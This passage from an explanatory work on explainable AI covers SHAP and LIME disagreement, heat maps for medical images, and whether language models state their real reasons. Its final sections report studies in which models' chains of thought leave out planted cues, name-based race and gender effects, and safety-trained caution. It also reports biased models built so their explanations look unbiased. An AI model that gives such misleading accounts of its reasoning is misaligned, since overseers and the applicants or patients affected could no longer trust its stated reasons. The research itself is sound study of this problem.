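Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the rule the provider really uses. An outsider sees only the rule the provider states. In their experiments, even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not statistically distinguish explanations chosen to avoid a sensitive fact from honestly chosen ones, because honest procedures already vary so much. The résumé employer with a pass mark of 40 might not be cherry-picking, since its two counterfactuals tie at one change each and any rule for breaking ties is arbitrary. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign of a poor ranking rule.

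### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They considered results to disagree when the methods named different top factors, ranked the top factors differently, or differed on whether a factor helped or hurt. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

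The researchers turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top k facts that two explanations share:

feature agreement = (number of facts in both top-k lists) / k

The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on several kinds of data. One model was a neural network that predicted defendants' risk ratings from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts by importance tended to run in opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, with its 20 facts, and worse still for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods applied to the news model, fewer than one in ten of the top places in the two rankings held the same word. Explanations of neural networks disagreed at least as much as explanations of simpler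 models. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendants and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because if a model relies on something absurd, the method that exposes this will look wrong.

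The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners had only arbitrary rules of thumb for resolving disagreements, or no idea how to resolve them. This figure deserves less weight because it is based on 14 people's descriptions of what they did at work.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong, since they may be measuring different things. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of software that detects floods in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but adds that methods in close agreement "can still be jointly wrong". Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in either *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, or *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for groups of cases where the methods already agree.

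### Equally good models

A deployer can also change the explanations by changing the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, their lists of the three most important facts differed, and in 8% the lists had nothing in common. In one comparison, sex could appear among the top three for one model but not for the other.

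The explanations may all be faithful here, because the models work differently. But when an employer chooses between two equally accurate screening models, it also chooses what rejected applicants will be told, and perhaps whether a fairness audit finds a problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution when the facts the models use are closely correlated. If one good model relies more on age and another more on years of experience, no single ranking of those facts by importance can be faithful to both models. The ranking must either change with the model or leave the order of the two facts open.

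### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, ask what someone can infer about a single model from a correct attribution. An applicant might want to know whether another year of experience would raise her score, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

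- **Complete:** the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the comparison group, so Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average f.
- **Linear:** if the model just adds up separate contributions from each fact, each fact gets the share it would get if its contribution were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up how steeply the output changes as the input moves from a baseline to the real case. The theorem does not cover LIME.

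The theorem also requires that the fact in question can vary gradually around the person's value, and that the comparison group includes values outside the range being asked about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the person and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem doesn't apply to the résumé screener, which uses two yes-or-no facts, but it could apply to a model that counted the months of a gap.

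Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might behave near the person, such as a score that rises with experience and one that falls. For any test that uses only the attribution to tell them apart:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of reporting correctly when the behaviour is absent. No such test can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

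In an invented example, two screeners score applicants on experience alone. Both give 50 to an applicant with five years, and both give past applicants an average of 60. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so experience gets a share of −10 in both cases. Yet one screener might add two points for a sixth year while the other takes two off. The share depends on how the model scores everyone else, and a flexible model can score them in whatever way produces the −10.

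This result concerns guarantees and does not show that SHAP misleads people about every real model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only cases similar to the person's, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

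People use SHAP values to predict the effect of a change, although the values are not meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

Some ways of explaining a model remain reliable despite the theorem. If the model is a weighted sum, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at the person's own values, is reliable for very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the fact in question and see what happens to the output. Testing one work gap for one applicant takes a single run, but in one example, reliably detecting whether ten pixels of an X-ray watermark affect the output takes roughly 20,000, even assuming that the output never changes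 too abruptly.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. By that standard, counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. Both methods can become informative if we already know that the model is simpler than that.

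### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt and colleagues conclude from this freedom of choice that post-hoc explanations cannot do what the law wants where interests conflict. They start from two claims already mentioned, that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output and that a deployer expecting a challenge has no incentive to be truthful. Applied to an employer, the rest of the argument runs:

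1. The employer controls the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data, so it can choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge.
2. An outsider cannot show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.
3. An outsider who is allowed to run the model can test it for discrimination directly, and so does not need the employer's explanation.

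Explanations would then be redundant at best, and at worst would make a bad decision look objective. Bordt and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to cooperative settings. They observe that people have a reason to explain honestly when a relationship will continue, because a false explanation damages trust later. An employer that has rejected an applicant may never hear from her again. Doctors and patients normally want the same thing from an explanation, but that can change once a patient alleges negligence.

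Their experiments show how much the employer's choices affect the explanation. They fitted two kinds of model to data on diabetes patients. The models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. In an invented example with two population groups, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost the whole attribution from one fact about her to another. It was also hard to judge from the explanations whether a model was any good. For a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's output for a model that was 96% accurate was hard to tell apart from its output for one trained on random labels.

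All of this can happen without the employer deceiving anyone, but deception is also possible. Hinns and colleagues cite researchers who built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations appear unbiased.

The argument is too pessimistic about counterfactuals, because one run of the model can expose a false one. An outsider cannot easily challenge the decision to mention the skill and leave out the gap, though. Testing the model directly does not eliminate explanations, because an examiner who removes the gap from an applicant's record and runs the model again has produced something very like a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests can resemble explanation methods and insist only that the examiner should design them, so they object mainly to letting the employer choose which question the explanation answers.

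### Fixing the choices in advance

Defenders of these methods reply that the choices can be specified. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that different baselines answer different questions, so the dependence is a fault only if someone hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. "Compared with an applicant who also had a gap, you lost 20 points for the missing skill" is honest. It helps an applicant who notices that the comparison leaves out any effect of the gap, but many applicants would not notice this.

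A regulator could go further and prescribe the comparison. If every employer had to compare rejected applicants with someone who had all the scored facts in their favour, the gap in the applicant's résumé would always appear in an explanation of her score. Hinns and colleagues also favour fixed, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. With a pass mark of 40, two would be enough to reveal the gap. If there were a hundred, someone would still have to choose which ones to give. Barocas and colleagues also warn that a company that gives out enough counterfactuals will reveal its model.

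Employers would then have to prove that they followed the procedure. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic way to do this. The employer commits to one model for everybody, and each explanation comes with a proof that it was computed from that model by an agreed algorithm. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. This would stop an employer from quietly switching models or altering results, but it would not improve a badly chosen comparison.

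Without such proofs, outside checks are difficult. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor, or a group of applicants, who collect many decisions with their explanations and look for contradictions. The number of cases they need can be enormous if the model uses many facts, presumably because an explanation that holds only for very similar people can be contradicted only by very similar people. (Von Luxburg is also a co-author of the papers by Bordt and by Günther, so much of this pessimistic theory comes from one research group, although Bilodeau and colleagues reached their theorem separately.)

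The law could also let the applicant choose the question. If she could ask what her score would have been without the gap, the employer would have to answer 40, whichever comparison it preferred. With a pass mark of 45, she would still have been rejected, but she would know that the gap had lowered her score by ten points.

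## Heat maps for medical images

A chest X-ray may contain four million pixels, none meaningful alone, so listing each pixel's share in the score would not help a doctor or a patient. Developers therefore often explain an image-reading network's output with a heat map, a coloured overlay meant to show which regions influenced it. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many large vendors of chest X-ray software mark suspected disease on the image with heat maps or similar markings.

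### How a heat map is made

For a gradient map, the computer works out how much the network's score for a disease would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest effects:

heat of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. The map can mislead because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a network already detects a tumour with very high confidence, a slight change to the tumour's pixels may hardly affect the score, and the tumour stays dark on the map.

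Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with larger regions. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for medical images, contain detectors that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a small grid of numbers that records how strongly it responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses these grids as follows:

1. Calculate how much the disease score would rise if each number in a detector's grid rose slightly.
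2. Average the results over the grid. The average is the detector's importance.
3. Multiply each grid by its detector's importance and add the grids together.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, then stretch the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, with Aₖ for the grid of detector k and Z for the number of positions in it:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over i, j of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

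Take an invented network with two detectors, one for rounded spots and one for lettering, and a grid that divides the X-ray into quarters.

| Quarter of the X-ray | Rounded spots (importance 0.5) | Lettering (importance 0.8) | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Upper right | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The hottest quarter contains the lettering, which has nothing to do with disease. A radiologist would see only the last column, and real detectors have no labels, so the map can show her where the network found something but not what it found.

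Grad-CAM is popular partly because engineers can apply it to an existing network without retraining, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* points out. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found it in 31 of 127 studies, while no other method appeared in more than five. But its maps are coarse. Saporta and colleagues describe a typical map as a 14-by-14 grid stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 140 by 140 pixels.

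### What a map invites a radiologist to conclude

A radiologist who sees a heat map highlight the tumour will probably conclude that the network detected the tumour and based its output on it. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that heat maps would let doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. But showing where the disease is (localisation) is different from showing what the network used (faithfulness).

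| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network used the tumour | Lights up the tumour | May light up anything |
| Network used the lettering | Lights up the lettering | May light up the tumour |

Saporta and colleagues worry most that a hospital will reject a sound network because an unfaithful map highlights the wrong place. For a patient, the case in the bottom right of the table may be worse, because the map would make a network that relies on lettering appear to rely on medically relevant parts of the scan.

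Medical papers often assume that if a heat map highlights the diseased area, it also shows what the network used. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, reports good overlap between Grad-CAM maps and regions experts marked on heart scans, and presents the maps as explanations that a cardiologist can validate by standard diagnostic criteria. A cardiologist can use those criteria to confirm that the highlighted area is diseased, but not that the network used it.

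### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested faithfulness by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot have depended on that learning.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, not medical images. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers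 were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that looked relevant. They also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any network, and got pictures much like the maps that had failed. Tumours have edges too, so a method that mostly traces edges could highlight a tumour regardless of what the network had used.

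A method can pass these tests and still be unfaithful, because passing shows only that its maps depend on the network in some way. The results also vary with the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation with images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation passed.

### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

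Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied these tests to chest X-rays. They tested eight methods on networks that detect collapsed lungs (10,675 images) or pneumonia (14,863 images). They measured localisation with a score that reaches 1 if a map highlights every pixel inside the reference marking and none outside it.

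| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average marking, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Separate network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average marking blends the markings from earlier patients, so it contains no information about the current X-ray. On pneumonia, it still outperformed every heat map method except XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image. Arun and colleagues recommend that hospitals wanting to locate disease use a network trained for that purpose.

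XRAI was the best method at locating disease but failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so a map can locate disease fairly well without depending much on what the network has learned. Grad-CAM passed the test on both datasets but located disease no better than the average marking.

Some of these results contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation passed on both datasets, while the plain gradient map failed on collapsed lungs. Arun and colleagues set their own criterion for passing. Randomising the network had to change a map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. A developer could therefore choose a version of the test that its preferred method passes.

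Arun and colleagues also trained pairs of networks of the same design and compared their maps. For collapsed lungs, the similarity between the two maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Two networks trained to locate the disease reached 0.98. As with the equally good models discussed earlier, such differences do not prove that the maps are unfaithful. Poor localisation does not prove it either, because a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. Much of the tube may lie outside the marked area, in which case a faithful map would score badly.

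Saporta and colleagues added a comparison with human performance. They applied seven methods to networks that look for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists marked the findings on the test X-rays, and other radiologists marked them independently to show how closely experts agree. The researchers then scored both the maps and the second set of human markings in two ways:

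- **Overlap:** the area inside both markings divided by the area inside either.
- **Hit rate:** how often the hottest point of the map, or the single point that a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference marking.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same map. One map of fluid around a lung had an overlap of only 0.078, but its hottest point was in the right place.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It had the most trouble with small or irregular findings. In the July 2022 preprint, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but higher than theirs for two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). These figures cover only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so they are of little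 use for judging the heat maps when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a warning.

The most puzzling result is for medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network identified almost perfectly which X-rays contained a device, yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something that tends to accompany devices, or it may have used the devices themselves and the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues stress that localisation scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They conclude that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions.

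### The COVID-19 detectors

Heat maps have nevertheless helped to expose a serious fault. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

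When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. To find out why, the researchers drew heat maps with a variant of integrated gradients. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

They then checked these suspicions in two other ways. First, they trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed the letters. Second, they edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image, the original network's odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, and its odds for the positive image fell by a factor of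 nearly 300. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal such a fault. DeGrave and colleagues found that the positioning of patients also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy there. They argue that hospitals should not use medical AI until someone has examined it with explanation methods. Their study supports examining networks this way before use, as long as experiments follow the maps, but it doesn't support showing clinicians a map with every scan.

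Heat maps can also miss faults that have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. A network that used the sharpness of the whole image might produce no hot spot that would reveal the fault.

### Many images and one image

An auditor who looks at several hundred maps can notice that they repeatedly highlight the lettering on the images. Random errors in single maps matter little because she is looking for a pattern. If the pattern suggests a fault, she can cover the letters and run the network again, so a false alarm wastes little time. Systematic errors can still mislead her. If the method traces edges, for example, five hundred maps would mostly show her where the edges are.

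A clinician sees one heat map and usually cannot test it by running the network on an altered scan. If the map highlights the spot she was already worried about, she may take it as independent support for her suspicion, although a map that misrepresents what the network relied on could look the same. If it highlights a corner of the image, she can't tell whether the network relied on that corner or the map is wrong. Only trials with clinicians can show how often these problems lead to worse decisions.

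Even auditors can conclude too much from heat maps. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averaged Grad-CAM maps over batches of 200 X-rays and concluded that the model generally focused on the lungs and ignored the borders. An average could hide a fault that affects only a few images. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 maps, gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and saw signs of attention to irrelevant artefacts in nine. Those nine would be a good place for an auditor to start. The plausibility score is not evidence that the maps are faithful to the model, and the review covered only X-rays that the network had classified correctly.

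Software can also hide how coarse a heat map is. *IHRAS*, a system that drafts radiology reports, identifies the body part under the highlighted area to name it in the report. The reader sees a precise anatomical term instead of a blurred patch of colour.

### Newer tests

Researchers increasingly test faithfulness directly, by removing the hottest parts of an image and measuring how quickly the network's confidence falls. The result depends on how they remove those parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and calculates how much "attention" to give each one. Lower scores in the table mean confidence fell faster.

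| How the researchers removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Painted it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Blocked it inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Painting the patches black made the best maps look scarcely better than a random order, probably because black patches are so unlike anything in a real scan that they disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are. Blocking the patches inside the network avoids this problem, and on that test Grad-CAM clearly found regions that mattered.

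This is better evidence for Grad-CAM than its overlap with tumours, but the test set had only 116 scans and the network classified just 57% of them correctly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with gradients, scored about the same but produced visibly different maps of scans without lesions. A radiologist's idea of what the network had used could therefore depend on which map they saw.

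Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have done worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked such models whether particular findings were present on chest X-rays. They hid small squares of each image one at a time, measured how far the model's answer shifted, and compared these shifts with a map of the model's attention. A faithful map would be hottest where hiding a square mattered most, giving a correlation close to 1. The main correlations were between −0.17 and −0.05 for three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general model. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly above zero. The maps were therefore almost unrelated to the parts of the image the models used. Five other ways of drawing the maps did not fix this.

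Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two conventional chest X-ray networks, whose Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' markings significantly better than shuffled maps did. But one of the conventional networks had only 21% of its heat inside the markings, about the same as the best MedGemma map, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. The vision-language models were also fairly small, and larger ones might do better.

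A model can use the right part of an image even if no map shows it. CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, does not expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area that radiologists had marked and checked whether the model's answers changed. They changed on one dataset but not clearly on another. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tries to improve a vision-language model itself by rewarding it during training when its heat maps align with a target. The trained model answered medical image questions better than the original, but this does not show that its heat maps of medical images are faithful.

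Vision-language models can also explain an answer in a sentence, such as "the outline of the heart is enlarged". Sadanandan and Behzadan tested heat maps, not sentences, but one of their results applies to both. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. If it described the outline of the patient's heart as its reason, the description might be accurate, but it could hardly be why the model gave that answer.

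## Whether language models state their real reasons

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences, which most patients and job applicants will find easier to follow than a heat map or a list of SHAP values. But SHAP values come from running the model on altered inputs, and a language model doesn't test which inputs affected its output before explaining it. It writes the explanation as it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If it rejects an applicant whose CV shows no project management since 2021, it is likely to cite that gap whether or not the gap affected the decision, and the explanation will be equally fluent and specific either way.

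A model may explain its answer afterward, or write a chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, but it isn't necessarily faithful. It may leave out a factor that affected the answer, or argue for an answer the model would have given anyway.

### Adding an influence

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models leave influences out of their stated reasons. They planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. For example, if the right answer to every worked example in the prompt is (A), a model can start to favour (A) in new questions. The models' answers followed such cues, but their reasoning gave other grounds and almost never mentioned the cues. Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same design.

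If a planted cue changes a model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. But employers and hospitals don't normally plant misleading cues, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical tests, cites later work that found similar after-the-fact justification with ordinary questions, at rates that varied widely between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises another difficulty. Better models may stop following the cues, leaving researchers with nothing to test even if the models' reasons are no more faithful than before.

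### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They collected chains of thought from a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off at the end of each sentence and asked for an answer each time. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning is missing or wrong, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

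The table's last two columns give roughly the average chance that the answer changed, across all the points where the researchers cut or damaged the reasoning.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 57 school and professional subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
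| Easy science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer correctly without reasoning. A model with 175 billion weights also relied on its reasoning less than one with 13 billion, changing its answer after reasoning less often on seven of the eight question sets. The models also relied less on their reasoning for easier addition problems.

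These models are old, but the pattern matters for hiring. Whether to interview someone is a yes-or-no question, which a model can answer without working through any steps, so its stated reasons are more likely to resemble those for the easy science questions than those for the algebra.

Stated reasoning that made no difference to an answer can still accurately describe how the answer was reached. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and then correctly list the features by which she recognised it. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and add that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

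### Comparing real and stated influences

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured both sides directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages or a patient's blood pressure.
2. Change or remove one concept at a time, ask the question again many times, and measure how far the answers shift. This is the concept's real effect.
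3. Count how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. This is its stated effect.
4. Calculate the correlation between the real and stated effects of all the concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence, and a score below 0 means that they tend to cite the less influential ones more often.

The real effect of a concept is:

effect = average over c′ of Σ P(y | c′) × ln[ P(y | c′) / P(y | c) ]

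Here c is the concept's original value, c′ stands for each alternative value, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. The result is 0 if the change makes no difference. In the nursing experiment described at the start, the 54-year-old's chance of selection rose from 26% to 70% when the researchers swapped the genders, so the effect of gender was:

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

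Its stated effect was 0. On average across the two versions, 84% of the explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills and 67% cited their ages.

The researchers applied the full method to three models that are now old. On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error overlap so much that the ranking means little. The explanations also left out influences other than bias. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The two GPT models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution that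 the models had learned in safety training, but their explanations left this out.

The scores were lower in medicine. On 30 questions about individual patients from American medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. One question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused to eat. The table shows three of the facts that could have influenced Claude's choice of long-term treatment.

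| Fact | Real effect | Share of explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor reading these explanations would check the vital signs and the refusal but would have no reason to check the note on the patient's mental state, which influenced the answer most. Across all the facts in the question, Matton and colleagues estimated a score of −0.27, but the margin of error includes zero.

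The method can make a true explanation look false when facts overlap. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear to have no effect even if the model used them. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with related concepts and suggest changing several at once. Overlap does not account for explanations that omit a fact with a large effect, so the evidence of omissions is stronger than the evidence of false claims.

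### Supplying what was missing

Employers often reject people for something their application lacks, and a language model may give the same kind of reason. One can test such a reason by adding the missing fact and asking again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tried this on small open models, with encyclopedia entries as the candidates instead of job applicants. The models chose among four or six entries to answer questions such as which of two films had the director who died later. They then named an entry they had ruled out and what it lacked. Rastogi added to that entry either a sentence with the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

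When one group of three models chose among four entries, supplying the missing fact moved the choice towards the edited entry more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The difference was not significant in a second group of models, or when the first group chose among six entries. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected entry than to an entry the model hadn't mentioned. An employer that added a missing qualification to a CV and saw the decision change would therefore also need to test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence to that CV before concluding that the stated reason was the real one.

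A simpler check found that in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the entry already contained that fact. If a screening model made the same mistake about a CV, a recruiter could catch it by reading the CV.

### Changing only the name on a résumé

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks produced the most direct evidence from hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or a white applicant, or a man or a woman. Every set of instructions told the model not to discriminate.

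These warnings appeared to work when the instructions were short and simple, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. When the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only yes or no, adding details about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10%.

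Wherever the models treated groups differently, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference, which suggests they were not the main cause.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none, even in tests with statistically significant gaps. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a test where it chose Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning gave other grounds every time.

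For those applicants, the stated reasons left out something that had decided the outcome. But an 11-point gap means the name probably made no difference to most of the other applicants, and a rejection letter that omitted race might have been accurate for them. Nobody could tell from the letters which group an applicant belonged to.

The researchers also intervened inside four open models. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for texts about Black and white people and took the difference, which gave them a direction that corresponds to race. They did the same for gender. During screening, they moved every list to the midpoint along each direction:

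v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

v is the original list, u is the direction, scaled to a length of one, and b is the position of the midpoint. The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It cost the models between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

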